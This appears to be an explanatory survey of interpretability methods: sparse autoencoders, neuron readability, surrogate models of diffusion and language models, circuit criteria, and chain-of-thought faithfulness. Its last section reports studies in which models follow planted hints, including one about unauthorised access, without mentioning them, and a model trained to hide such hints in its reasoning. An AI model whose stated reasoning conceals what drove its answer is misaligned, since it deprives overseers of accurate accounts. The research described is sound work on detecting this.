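*SAEBench* (2025), a widely used set of tests, compared SAEs trained on the finished Pythia-1B model with SAEs trained on a random version of it. The SAEs from the finished model did much better on most supervised tests, but only slightly better on label scores. However, even an ordinary classifier finds less information in a random network's activations, so a low score may be due to the network rather than the SAE. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026), David Chanin also concluded that two of the benchmark's tests should not be used. One of them had provided some of the best evidence for the trained network, and the other had favoured the random one.

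Another reply is that the labelling procedure explains part of the overlap. The forum thread *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update* attributes this view to the interpretability researchers Adam Karvonen and Sam Marks, who accepted the result as valid.

The most promising reply is to measure computation instead of labels. *Jacobian Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), which shares several authors with the study of random transformers, examines how features entering a layer affect features leaving it. In trained networks, each outgoing feature depended on far fewer incoming ones than in random networks, even with ordinary SAEs. This is evidence that SAE features correspond to something the network learned to compute, but not that any particular label is right.

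Neither group of critics rejects SAEs. Heap and colleagues do not claim that SAEs miss what training adds to a model, and Korznikov and colleagues describe their work as a criticism of the tests.

### What activates a feature and what it does

A label written from activating passages describes when a feature fires. The feature's effect depends on the direction it adds and on what later layers do with that direction, and the labelling model is given neither. In *SAEs Are Good for Steering – If You Select the Right Features* (2025), Dana Arad and colleagues scored features separately for how they respond to input and how they affect output, and found that few scored highly on both. A feature chosen by its label to change a model's behaviour may therefore have little effect, or a different effect from the one the label suggests.

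The same gap exists for neurons. In many recent language models, a neuron computes its activation $a$ from the incoming vector $x$ by multiplying two numbers, and then adds a fixed output vector to the model's running total:

$$a=\mathrm{SiLU}(w_{\text{gate}}\cdot x)\,(w_{\text{up}}\cdot x),\qquad \text{contribution}=a\,w_{\text{out}}$$

The SiLU function is close to zero for large negative inputs and nearly equal to its input for large positive ones, so the first factor acts as a gate. The second factor can be positive or negative. A neuron with an activation of −2 adds $-2w_{\text{out}}$, which favours the tokens that $w_{\text{out}}$ would suppress. A neuron's positive and negative sides, known as poles, can therefore have quite different meanings.

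Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, describe a neuron in a Llama model that fires on text about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and on text about the author of the Gospel of John. In both cases, the neuron makes the token "John" more likely, but an automatic description of when it fires does not mention John. The neuron looks polysemantic because its inputs seem unrelated, even though it has one simple effect on the output.

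Shone and Dunlap sampled many more neurons in work published on Anthropic's alignment blog. They found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1 percent of cases or fewer. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), they chose neurons by both their inputs and their outputs. These neurons detected harmful text better than keyword search, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

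### Are neurons already readable?

These findings are part of a wider return to studying neurons in 2026. In the October essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire argues that the field misread its early evidence for superposition, some of which he helped produce. If he is right, researchers can study most neurons directly, without first using an SAE to untangle them.

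Rotating the latents of a VAE changes nothing that matters, but rotating the inputs to a layer of neurons does, because the activation function acts on each neuron separately. For example, if two neurons have inputs 3 and −3 and the activation function replaces negative numbers with zero, the outputs are 3 and 0. Rotating the inputs by 45 degrees, as before, changes them to 0 and −4.24, and both outputs become 0. The rotated axes are therefore not interchangeable with the originals, so training may favor lining concepts up with neurons, although this doesn't prove that it does.

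Cammarata begins with InceptionV1, an image classifier that Google researchers built in 2014. One famous neuron responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. In another example, which he and Chris Olah published in 2020, the network seemed to store a car feature across unrelated dog neurons. Cammarata now says the network wasn't storing the feature there, because no later neuron recovers it from that combination. He attributes the difficulty of interpreting the last layer to faults in the architecture and weak tools. After standard improvements to the architecture, with the same model size and training data, he judged 99 to 100 percent of the last layer's neurons easy to interpret, compared with almost none in the original.

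From preliminary audits of the language model Qwen3-32B, he estimates that about 90 percent of neuron poles have one main job, about 7 percent have two related jobs, and 2 to 4 percent are not yet understood. In 2023, an OpenAI project he started had found only about 1.7 percent of neurons interpretable in a much older model. He attributes most of the remaining confusion to recursive generalization, his term for neurons developing new uses from old ones. For example, one neuron first detected "iy", then "diy", and eventually "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy".

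Cammarata acknowledges how much these percentages depend on what counts as one job. For example, a neuron for the *Titanic* also responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines, which he counts as related. Finding a connection between a neuron's uses afterwards is easier than writing a label that works on new text. The uses of the "iy" neuron make sense together once someone has traced its growth, but nobody who knew only that it detects "iy" would have predicted that it fires on "do it yourself".

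Even without superposition, neurons can have more than one meaning. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* explains that two features can lie at an angle across two neurons, like the rotated size and brightness, and make both neurons polysemantic even though there are enough dimensions for both features. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) reports that SAEs found readable features in that network's early layers that were not apparent in single neurons, including detectors for curves at missing angles. Single neurons may therefore not fully explain even Cammarata's main example.

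#### Objections and further tests

*Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises reporting by MIT Technology Review, gives the main objections to the essay. Christopher Potts of Stanford University called it little more than a hunch and said it does not make the underlying problems easier. However, in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* (2025), Potts wrote that the field's success stories were multiplying quickly. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit, wrote that researchers understand less than 0.01 percent of the inner workings of leading models and that the essay gives the public an unrealistic picture.

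Potts's criticism was fair for the essay's language-model figures, which Cammarata called preliminary. In November, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), which Cammarata co-authored, reported tests on a newer Qwen model. AI agents experimented on neurons and then wrote descriptions of them. Another model used each description to predict whether the neuron would fire on a passage, with 95 percent accuracy. However, the comparison passages were random text, so a vague description might do nearly as well.

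In a second, more demanding test, the researchers ablated a neuron, which damaged the model's predictions, and then replaced its strong activations with values that a model guessed token by token from the description. The guessed values repaired 73 percent of the damage that the method could repair. A merely plausible description would not achieve this, because the values had to restore the model's predictions. Tigges and colleagues also accept that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic.

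Their results mostly concern strong activations. The Qwen model is a mixture of experts, which sends each token to a few groups of neurons. Ablating the weakest 92.2 percent of activations in those groups raised the model's loss by 2.9 percent, but the weak activations could still contain features that matter in rare cases. *Anthropic's SoLU (Softmax Linear Unit)*, a forum discussion of a 2022 attempt to make neurons more readable, raises this possibility. In that design, features that did not line up with neurons may have survived in weak activations, which a later step in the network scaled back up.

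Hilton's objection concerns the whole model, so readable neurons do not answer it by themselves. In a pseudonymous forum post, *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) measured how many neurons each of 23 open models needs per token to keep loss from rising by more than 2.9 percent. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9 percent in the smallest model to 21.5 percent in the largest. But the largest has 36 times as many neurons, so the number needed rose from about 14,000 to 286,000.

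Even with a perfect one-line description of each of those neurons, the list for a single token would fill more than 5,000 pages. It would also leave out how the neurons act on one another, and Cammarata acknowledges that it is still unknown how much combinations of neurons matter. To explain one output, a researcher still has to find the few hundred neurons or features that contributed most to it and trace the connections between them.

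## Explaining the computation with a simpler surrogate model

Researchers can build a surrogate, a simpler model that imitates the original, and study that instead of tracing connections among hundreds of neurons. If the surrogate matches the original on some measure, they infer that what is true inside the surrogate is also true of the original. This inference can fail even when the match is perfect. For example, one program might multiply numbers by repeated addition and another by looking up the answer in a table. Their outputs would be identical, but a correct description of how one works would be false of the other.

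Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, compare surrogates to the organisms that biologists study in place of the ones they care about. They point out that a surrogate can match the original's behaviour through a different mechanism. A surrogate is more convincing if it also predicts details that its designers did not fit, or the effects of interventions on the original. The two surrogates below, a formula derived from theory and a trained network, have each passed some such tests.

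### A formula for new pictures

In a diffusion model, the direction of each denoising step comes from the score, which is the gradient of the log-probability of the noisy image and so points towards more probable images. In *An analytic theory of creativity in convolutional diffusion models*, Kamb and Ganguli (2025) try to explain why diffusion models generate new images, even though a model that learned the score of its training set perfectly could only reproduce training images.

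To see why, let $y$ be a training image and $x$ the noisy picture at step $t$. The corrupting process multiplies $y$ by $\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}$ and adds Gaussian noise of variance $1-\bar\alpha_t$, where $\bar\alpha_t$ falls from 1 to 0 as the noise builds up. The exact score is

$$s_t(x)=\frac{1}{1-\bar\alpha_t}\sum_{y}W_t(y\mid x)\left(\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,y-x\right)$$

The weight $W_t(y\mid x)$ is the probability that the noisy picture started out as the training image $y$. Each training image pulls on the picture in proportion to its weight. As the picture moves closer to a training image, that image's weight rises and its pull gets stronger.

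Suppose images have one pixel, and the training set contains one black image (−1) and one white image (+1). If the noisy pixel is 0.5 when $\bar\alpha_t$ is 0.5, the white image has a weight of 80 percent. If the pixel is still 0.5 when $\bar\alpha_t$ reaches 0.9, the white image's weight is 99.99 percent. The process therefore settles on one training image.

Real diffusion models draw new pictures, so they must fail to learn the exact score. Kamb and Ganguli trace this failure to two properties of convolutional networks, which apply the same small filters to every part of a picture. One is locality, which means that the score at a pixel depends only on nearby pixels. The other is translation symmetry, which means that shifting the input shifts the output by the same amount. The best approximation to the exact score under both constraints is

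$$s_t(x)_i=\frac{1}{1-\bar\alpha_t}\sum_{p}W_t(p\mid x_{\Omega_i})\left(\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,p_0-x_i\right)$$

Here $x_i$ is the pixel at location $i$, and $x_{\Omega_i}$ is the patch of the noisy picture around it. The sum runs over every patch $p$ of every training image, and $p_0$ is the centre pixel of $p$. The weight is now the probability that the noisy patch came from $p$. Distant parts of the picture can therefore come to match patches from different training images.

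The formula can combine patches from different training images and move them to new locations only if it has both locality and translation symmetry. With translation symmetry alone, it yields only shifted copies of training images. Locality alone still allows it to combine patches from different images, but each patch has to stay at its original location.

Kamb and Ganguli prove that if the process converges, every pixel of the finished picture equals the centre pixel of the training patch that most resembles the patch around it. For example, if the training set is one all-black and one all-white image and patches are 3 × 3 pixels, every pixel in a generated picture must have the majority colour of the patch centred on it. Stripes two pixels wide meet this condition, because six of the nine pixels match the centre, but stripes one pixel wide do not. The number of pictures that meet it grows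 exponentially with the size of the picture, even though the training set has only two images.

#### How well the formula predicts real networks

Kamb and Ganguli generated pictures from the same starting noise with the formula and with trained networks, then compared them pixel by pixel. For the best-matching convolutional network on each of four datasets of small images, the median $r^2$ was 0.94 to 0.96, where 1 is a perfect match. In their breakdown by type of network, the medians range from 0.89 to 0.96.

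The formula has only one quantity fitted to the trained networks, the size of the patch at each denoising step. The patch shrinks as the picture takes shape, and near the end it is less than about five pixels across. This explains why image generators are known for drawing the wrong number of sleeves or trouser legs. Parts of a picture more than a few pixels apart turn into sleeves or legs without any information about how many there are already. When a network trained on pictures of clothing drew trousers with three legs, the formula often drew them too. Reproducing a network's mistakes is good evidence for a surrogate, since nobody designed the formula to make them.

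Most modern image generators also have attention layers, which connect distant parts of the picture and so break the assumption of locality. On 100 pictures from such a network, the median $r^2$ fell to about 0.77. The formula for the exact score, which can only reproduce training images, reached 0.48 on the same pictures, so 0.48 is a better baseline than zero. In many cases the network seemed to form a recognisable object from the patchwork that the theory predicted, which the theory does not explain.

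### Where the locality comes from

The match in outputs supports the claim that convolutional diffusion models work locally, but it does not show why. Kamb and Ganguli attribute this locality to the architecture, whereas Lukoianov, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Locality in Image Diffusion Models Emerges from Data Statistics*, attribute it to the images. In photographs, neighbouring pixels are strongly correlated and distant ones much less, so a good denoiser gains little from using distant pixels. Lukoianov and colleagues show that the best possible linear denoiser has similar locality to a deep network. On specialised datasets, the patterns of dependence look very different.

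The survey *Geometry and Stochastic Analysis of Flow and Diffusion Models* (2026) reports that the most accurate formula so far combines Kamb and Ganguli's constrained score with a form of locality derived from the data.

In *Diffusion Models, Denoiser Architecture and Creativity*, Levine and Weiss (2026) argue that neither locality nor the training data is enough to explain what a diffusion model generates. They trained several versions of a U-Net, the usual convolutional network for diffusion, on the same 1,000 photographs of faces and generated images from the same starting noise. Since the data and noise were the same, the differences between the images must have come from the networks.

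| Version of the U-Net | Generated pictures |
|---|---|
| Standard, with 3 pooling layers | New and fairly realistic faces |
| 4 pooling layers (each pixel depends on a larger area) | Mostly copies of training images |
| 2 pooling layers (each pixel depends on a smaller area) | Highly distorted faces |
| Fewer channels, same area | Blurred faces |

The blurred faces are the best evidence against a purely local account, because the network that produced them drew on the same area as the standard one. The result shows that data alone cannot explain why some networks copy and others do not, though it doesn't refute Lukoianov and colleagues' claim that data shape the locality of networks that work well. Training matters too. *Understanding diffusion models requires rethinking (again) generalization* (2026) points out that an architecture determines only which functions a network could learn,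 while the optimiser selects one of them.

The theory has also begun to extend beyond images with continuous pixel values. *A Boltzmann Kernel for Discrete Diffusion* (2026) derives a similar formula for models that corrupt data by swapping in random tokens. For models that mask tokens, as Steerling-8B does, it finds that analyzing the denoising process alone is not enough to determine what the model generates, even with locality and translation symmetry.

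The formula also requires a lot of computation despite its simple form, because it sums over every patch in the training set for each pixel at each step. A training set of 50,000 images of 32 × 32 pixels has about 51 million patches. Neogi and Iqbal (2026), in *Information spreading in diffusion models from effective field theory*, therefore use a technique from physics to describe the early steps with a few parameters. Their equation predicts how quickly distant pixels become related in a toy example and in handwritten digits, but it does not predict individual pictures.

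### Training a surrogate for a language model

Nobody has derived a comparable formula for a large language model, so researchers train a surrogate instead. In a transformer, attention layers alternate with multilayer perceptron (MLP) layers, whose neurons process the information at each token. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) replaces the MLP layers with a cross-layer transcoder. A sparse autoencoder rebuilds an activation from a few features, whereas a transcoder imitates a step of the computation by using a few features to predict an MLP layer's output.

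In a cross-layer transcoder, each feature reads the model's state at one layer and can contribute to the output of that layer and all later ones. If $x^\ell$ is the state at layer $\ell$, the feature activations $a^\ell$ and the predicted output $\hat y^\ell$ are

$$a^{\ell}=\mathrm{JumpReLU}\left(W_{\mathrm{enc}}^{\ell}x^{\ell}\right),\qquad \hat y^{\ell}=\sum_{\ell'\le\ell}W_{\mathrm{dec}}^{\ell'\to\ell}a^{\ell'}$$

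JumpReLU sets values below a threshold to zero. The training loss resembles that of a sparse autoencoder. The Anthropic researchers trained transcoders with up to 10 million features for a small 18-layer model and up to 30 million for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model from 2024. In the largest versions, an average of 88 features were active per token for the small model and 235 for Haiku.

When the transcoder replaced every MLP layer in the 18-layer model, the most likely next token matched the original model's on 50 percent of test prompts. The test excluded prompts where the original was wrong and easy prompts where it gave its prediction a probability of at least 80 percent. Even so, a surrogate whose predictions differ this often is a poor basis for conclusions about the original.

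Ameisen and colleagues therefore build a corrected surrogate for each prompt. They add the transcoder's errors back in at every layer and fix the attention weights at their values from the original run. These corrections guarantee that the surrogate's output matches the original model's exactly, as the remainder does in Steerling-8B, so the match is not evidence that the surrogate computes the answer in the same way.

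The correction makes it possible to draw an attribution graph, a diagram of how features influenced one another and the output on that prompt. Its nodes are the prompt's tokens, the active features, the errors and the possible outputs. The connection from feature $s$ to feature $t$ has the value

$$A_{s\to t}=a_s\,w_{s\to t}$$

where $a_s$ is the activation of $s$ and $w_{s\to t}$ is the effect on $t$ of each unit of activation. If $a_s$ is 2 and the weight is 1.5, then $s$ contributes 3 to the input of $t$. The contributions to a feature add up to its total input, because fixing the attention weights leaves only linear steps between features.

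A short prompt can produce millions of connections. A program removes the least influential nodes. This typically reduces the number of nodes by a factor of ten and the amount of behaviour explained by 20 percent. People then group features with related meanings by hand.

### The capital of the state containing Dallas

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which it completed with "Austin". The model could have produced this answer in two steps, first identifying the state as Texas and then retrieving its capital, or it could have learned a direct association between Dallas and Austin.

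In the attribution graph, features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with features for capitals to promote "Austin". The graph also contained a shortcut from Dallas to "Austin".

The researchers then tested the graph by intervening in the original model. Suppressing the Dallas features weakened the Texas features but hardly affected the features for naming a capital, and the model answered with other state capitals. Suppressing the features for naming a capital made the model answer with something other than a capital.

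In the most direct test, the researchers ran a similar prompt about Oakland and noted which features represented California. They then ran the Dallas prompt again with the Texas features suppressed and the California ones activated, and the model answered "Sacramento".

Šekrst and Geld consider this kind of test the best standard available because the answer comes from the original model and could have contradicted the graph. They also note a limit: the features still belong to the transcoder. The swap shows that the model can get from a state to its capital, and the effect of suppressing the Dallas and Texas features is evidence that it did so here. But the experiment doesn't measure how much of the original answer came from the shortcut. The interventions also push features well outside their normal range, and a strong enough push might activate routes the model would not otherwise use.

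*MicroLens* (2026) repeated the test on Google's Gemma-3-4B, reading activations without a transcoder. Replacing Texas with California at the word "Dallas" again produced "Sacramento", but the same replacement elsewhere in the computation made the model name a state instead.

*LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (2026) automates the grouping of features and tests it on 100 questions of this type, half about US states and half about countries. Its program found a group for the intermediate place in 97 of them. Suppressing the group lowered the probability of the correct answer, and doubling its activation raised it, including on questions the model had got wrong. The evidence is strong for this type of question, but researchers had already picked this type because its steps are easy to identify.

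*ADAG* (2026), another automatic method, found that many groups in a Llama model's graph for the Dallas question barely affected the answer. The probability of "Austin" was 96.5 percent after an intervention on a group labelled "western state capitals" and 52.7 percent after one on a group labelled "Dallas Texas". So even the group that seems to contain the key step did not control the answer by itself.

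### What the transcoder leaves out

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that attribution graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and their published examples come from these successes.

The transcoder does not reproduce the MLP layers exactly. Its average error, as a share of the signal, was 11.5 percent for the 18-layer model and 21.7 percent for Claude 3.5 Haiku. In a graph, the errors appear as nodes with no inputs, so nobody can trace them further back. In one example graph, about 61 percent of the influence on the output led back to the prompt, and the rest started at error nodes. When a user hid a request for malware in scrambled letters, nearly all the nodes at the scrambled words were error nodes, so the graph could not show what had led the model to refuse.

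The graph also doesn't explain why the model attends to particular parts of the text. Ameisen and colleagues give the example of a text that mentions "Aunt Sally" and later breaks off after "Aunt". The graph shows that the model wrote "Sally" because "Sally" appeared earlier, but not why the model attended to that word. For a multiple-choice question about the end of the Second World War, the graph shows that the model answered "B" because features had marked B as correct, but not how they came to do so.

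The graphs also normally leave out inactive features. Claude 3.5 Haiku has features for declining to answer, and its features for familiar names suppress them. Explaining why the model invented a fact would require knowing why the declining features were inactive.

The surrogate can also show a simpler mechanism than the original model uses. On a prompt comparing Zagreb and Croatia with Copenhagen and its country, the graph from transcoders built separately for each layer shows a seven-step chain of Copenhagen features. The cross-layer transcoder merges this chain into features at layer 1. The resulting graph is easier to read, but if the original model strengthens its representation of Copenhagen layer by layer, the graph hides that process.

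To measure such differences, Ameisen and colleagues made the same changes to features in the corrected surrogate and in the original model. The effects were similar in direction one layer later, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8, but the differences grew considerably from layer to layer. A graph is therefore more reliable for neighbouring steps than for a long chain of steps.

A graph can be right about the broad mechanism and wrong about details. For 36 + 59, the graph for Claude 3.5 Haiku has one route that estimates the sum and another that computes its last digit. Suppressing the features for a number ending in 6 changed the answer from 95 to 98, as if the model had added 9 and 9 in the last place and kept the rest of the answer. By the same logic, suppressing the features for 9 should have given 92, because 6 + 6 ends in 2, but the model answered 91. Both interventions changed only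 the last digit, as the graph implied, but the graph did not reliably predict the new digit.

In May 2025, Anthropic released software that builds attribution graphs for open models. *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) says that these graphs only partially reveal a model's steps.

### When is a circuit good enough?

Researchers can also use part of the original model as the surrogate. They choose a few components, called a circuit, and ablate everything else. If the circuit still does the task, they offer it as an explanation of how the whole model does it.

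Kevin Wang and colleagues set out three criteria for circuits in *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022). Let $F(M)$ be the performance of the full model $M$, $F(C)$ the performance of the circuit $C$, and $M\setminus K$ the model without a set of components $K$.

- **Faithfulness:** the circuit performs about as well as the model, so $|F(M)-F(C)|$ is small.
- **Completeness:** removing the same components from both has about the same effect, so $|F(M\setminus K)-F(C\setminus K)|$ is small for every set $K$ in the circuit.
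- **Minimality:** every component $v$ matters in some situation, so for some set $K$ in the circuit, removing $v$ as well as $K$ changes performance considerably.

Together, these criteria can handle redundancy, which sufficiency and comprehensiveness could not in the example of the two French instructions. Suppose either of two attention heads, A or B, is enough for a task, and a third head does nothing.

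| Circuit | Faithful? | Complete? | Minimal? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | No: without A, the circuit fails but the model continues with B | Yes |
| A and B | Yes | Yes | Yes: B matters once A is gone |
| A, B and the idle head | Yes | Yes | No: the idle head never matters |

Only the circuit with both A and B meets all three criteria. But the circuit that Wang and colleagues found for their task has 26 heads, and so about 67 million subsets, of which researchers can only check a sample.

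#### The effect of the ablation method

Wang and colleagues studied how GPT-2 completes sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the store, John bought flowers for". The model should prefer "Mary" to "John", and they measured how much of this preference the circuit preserved:

$$\text{recovered}=100\times\frac{F_{\text{Mary}}-F_{\text{John}}}{M_{\text{Mary}}-M_{\text{John}}}$$

Here $F$ and $M$ are the logits of the circuit and the full model. The circuit recovered 87 percent of the full model's preference for "Mary" over "John". In *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) varied the test by ablating connections instead of whole heads, replacing activations with values from another prompt instead of an average, or ablating at every word instead of selected ones. Some combinations gave scores above 100 percent, which means the circuit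 prefers "Mary" more strongly than the full model does, and others gave scores below zero, which means it prefers "John".

The score also depended on whether the percentage was calculated before or after averaging over prompts. Suppose the model's preference is 4 on one prompt and 0.5 on another, and the circuit's is 3 and 1.5. Both average 2.25, so averaging first gives the circuit a score of 100 percent. Calculating the percentage for each prompt first gives 75 and 300, which average about 188 percent. Wang and colleagues averaged first, which can hide large errors on individual prompts.

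Whether a test corrupts or restores components also affects which ones it finds. When a task needs two components together, corrupting either one makes the model fail, but restoring only one in a corrupted run does not fix the failure. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) notes that in circuits where each step depends on the others, tests that corrupt components find all of them, while tests that restore components find only the output.

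Miller and colleagues argue that the ablation helps define the task, and they don't conclude that the scores are meaningless. Setting activations to zero removes information that is the same in every prompt, such as the fact that the sentence calls for a name. Replacing them with an average over similar prompts keeps that information. To pass the test with zeros, a circuit has to compute that a name is needed as well as which name it is. With averages, it only has to compute which name.

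Miller and colleagues support this with tiny transformers that researchers had compiled from known programs, so the correct circuit was known. Three automatic search methods had seemed to make mistakes on these models. All three recovered the correct circuit perfectly when Miller and colleagues defined it with the same type of ablation that the searches used and had all of the searches work on connections.

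Benchmarks let researchers compare methods under the same set of choices. In 2025, Aaron Mueller and colleagues released the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, which tests methods for finding circuits and for locating internal variables. Methods based on attribution or on learning which connections to keep were best at finding circuits. Features from sparse autoencoders were no better than ordinary neurons for locating variables.

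### Causal abstraction

A circuit specifies where a computation happens, but not what it computes. Causal abstraction, a framework that Atticus Geiger and colleagues brought to neural networks, tests whether a network carries out a proposed algorithm. A mapping links each variable in the algorithm to a set of activations in the network. If the mapping is right, changing a variable in the algorithm and making the corresponding change to its activations should lead to the same output.

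For the Dallas question, the algorithm might look up the city's state and then that state's capital. To test this, a researcher runs the network on a prompt about Oakland, copies the activations that supposedly hold the state, and inserts them into the run about Dallas. If the algorithm is right, the network should now answer "Sacramento". Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of such swaps in which the network's output matches the algorithm's.

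Even a perfect score on this strict test does not guarantee a unique explanation. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a tiny network to compute exclusive or (XOR), which returns 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. An algorithm can compute XOR as "at least one, but not both" or as "the first without the second, or the second without the first". The network had two hidden layers of three neurons each, so they could check every possible circuit.

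One study found 85 circuits that each reproduced a network's behaviour perfectly. On average, each circuit's activations were consistent with about 536 different interpretations as logical operations. The study also started from two candidate algorithms and found that both could be mapped onto the network with perfect interchange accuracy, in 159 ways in total.

The problem was worse in larger networks. As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations that began with a circuit rose from 38 to 910,000. Training a network on up to four tasks at once reduced the number, perhaps because the network had less spare capacity. Language models learn many tasks, so they might have fewer alternative explanations for each behaviour. But the researchers also found 3,209 valid circuits in the last layers of a larger network that distinguishes handwritten 0s from 1s.

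#### Does it matter if there are several explanations?

Méloux and colleagues discuss the pragmatic reply that an explanation is adequate if it predicts the model's behaviour and lets people control it. Physicists, for example, use whichever formulation of classical mechanics is convenient, because the rival formulations make the same predictions. This reply is good for someone who wants to change a model's answer, since any circuit that works will do. It is weaker for an auditor who wants to know whether a model used someone's gender to reach a decision. Two circuits could both reproduce the decision while only one includes gender, and the auditor would need to know which one the model uses. Choosing the smallest circuit does not solve this problem, because several can be equally small.

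Another reply is that circuits that look different may still carry out the same computation. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) cites a study that found this when it varied the inputs for a single task. The paper's own circuits, which came from varying the analysis in defensible ways, were not interchangeable when tested. The reply therefore holds for only some sets of circuits, so researchers have to test each set.

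A model may also use several mechanisms at once. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* describes work on Llama 2 7B in which parallel pathways produced the same answer during step-by-step reasoning. Two circuits can then both be correct but incomplete, like heads A and B.

More recent evidence comes from real language models. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (November 2026) took groups of neurons that an ordinary experiment would report as the cause of an answer and tested every subset in pretrained models from three families. Alternative circuits were common when the model's confidence in its answer was low and less common when it was high. But setting neurons to zero gave completely different results from replacing the same neurons' values with those from other inputs, so even the number of alternatives depends on the ablation method.

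## Explanations that language models give of themselves

Anyone who can use a language model can ask it to explain itself, even without access to its activations or training data. These explanations take three forms, and each has to match something different to be faithful.

A language model generates a chain of thought before its answer. This reasoning becomes input for the text that follows, so it can be part of the computation that produces the answer. A chain of thought is faithful if its steps actually led to the answer and it leaves out nothing that made an important difference.

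A justification given after an answer cannot have influenced that answer. To be faithful, it has to describe the computation that already produced the answer. When Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku how it had added 36 and 59, it said that it had added the ones, carried the 1 and added the tens, which is the method taught in schools. Its attribution graph instead contained two parallel routes. The model probably learned to explain addition from human explanations and learned to do addition separately.

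A self-prediction is a statement about what the model would do in another case, such as "I would give the same diagnosis if the patient were 70". It is correct if it matches the model's behaviour, which anyone can check by running that case. Like a surrogate, a self-prediction can be right about the behaviour without describing the mechanism.

Models can also justify answers they did not give. In *When Do Explanations Help In-Context Learning?* (Dhaini, Dejl and colleagues, 2026), researchers had models explain the correct answers to questions they had got wrong. These explanations could not be faithful accounts of the original answers, but as worked examples in later prompts, they helped accuracy more on average than the models' explanations of their own wrong answers.

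### Planting a hint

Miles Turpin and colleagues introduced the best-known test of chains of thought in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023). They added a bias to the prompt, for example by making (A) the correct answer in every worked example. Across 13 reasoning tasks, these biases lowered the accuracy of GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 by up to 36 percentage points. They read 426 explanations that supported a biased answer, and only one mentioned the bias.

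Those models wrote out their reasoning because the prompt asked them to. Developers later trained reasoning models, which write long chains of thought by default. Anthropic's *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025) tested two of them, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek R1, on multiple-choice questions with and without a hint. One hint was a remark that a Stanford professor favoured a particular answer. Another was an answer that the model had supposedly obtained through unauthorised access.

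The researchers counted how often a model's reasoning mentioned the hint when the model had switched to the hinted answer. Claude mentioned it 25 percent of the time and R1 39 percent. For the hint about unauthorised access, the rates were 41 percent for Claude and 19 percent for R1.

Some of these switches would have happened by chance, so the raw rates need a correction. Let $p$ be the rate of switching to the hinted answer, $q$ the rate of switching to any other answer, and $n$ the number of options. If chance switches are spread evenly, the share of switches to the hinted answer that the hint caused is

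$$\alpha=1-\frac{q}{(n-2)\,p}$$

Suppose a model answering four-option questions switches to the hinted answer 30 percent of the time and to the two remaining answers a combined 6 percent of the time, an average of 3 percent each. Chance then accounts for 3 of the 30 points, so $\alpha$ is $1 - 3/30$, or 0.9. If the reasoning mentions the hint in 27 percent of the switches to the hinted answer, the corrected rate is 27/0.9, or 30 percent.

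Anthropic also trained a model in six environments that rewarded it for following a planted hint to a wrong answer. The model learned to follow the hint on more than 99 percent of prompts. In five of the environments, it mentioned the hint in its reasoning less than 2 percent of the time.

How often a model mentions a hint that influenced its answer depends heavily on the model and the hint. In *Are DeepSeek R1 and Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (2025), James Chua and Owain Evans found that R1 mentioned such hints 59 percent of the time, compared with 7 percent for a DeepSeek model without reasoning training.

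#### What an unmentioned hint shows

If a hint changed the answer and the reasoning doesn't mention the hint, the reasoning has left out a cause. But the written steps may still have contributed to the answer. A model might work through a problem, narrow the options to B and C, and settle on C because of the hint. Its account of how it eliminated A and D could then be accurate. The test also doesn't detect the opposite error, in which the reasoning cites a hint that had no effect.

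Most of these hints are also so simple that a model can follow them without writing anything. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, repeated the experiment in 2025 with hints that took several steps to decode. The models' reasoning nearly always showed that they had used the hint. The low rates in the earlier tests may therefore be weak evidence about tasks that require long reasoning.

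In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) raise another objection, which they call the vanishing signal problem. Newer models are less likely to follow a planted hint, so each test yields fewer cases to examine. A developer could then report fewer unfaithful explanations even if the explanations had not improved. They also note that Anthropic acknowledged in its documentation for Claude Sonnet 4.5 that it had no viable dedicated test of reasoning faithfulness.

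Iván Arcuschin and colleagues looked for unfaithful reasoning without planting hints. They asked models whether X was larger than Y and, separately, whether Y was larger than X. Some models answered yes to both and gave a plausible argument each time. Such a contradiction suggests that at least one answer came from something other than the stated argument, such as a general tendency to say yes. This test has the same problem as tests that use hints, since the strongest models of 2025 rarely contradicted themselves this way.

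### Changing the written reasoning

Changing a model's written steps tests more directly whether the model uses them. In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023), Tamera Lanham and colleagues at Anthropic cut the reasoning off partway and made the model answer immediately. They also inserted mistakes, paraphrased the text, or replaced it with dots. On three of eight tasks, the model's answer with the full chain of thought differed from its answer with no reasoning less than 10 percent of the time. On a set of algebra problems, the two answers differed more than 60 percent of the time.

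If inserting a mistake into a model's written reasoning changes its answer, the answer depends on that reasoning. The original reasoning may still be incomplete, since a hint could have shaped both the reasoning and the answer without being mentioned.

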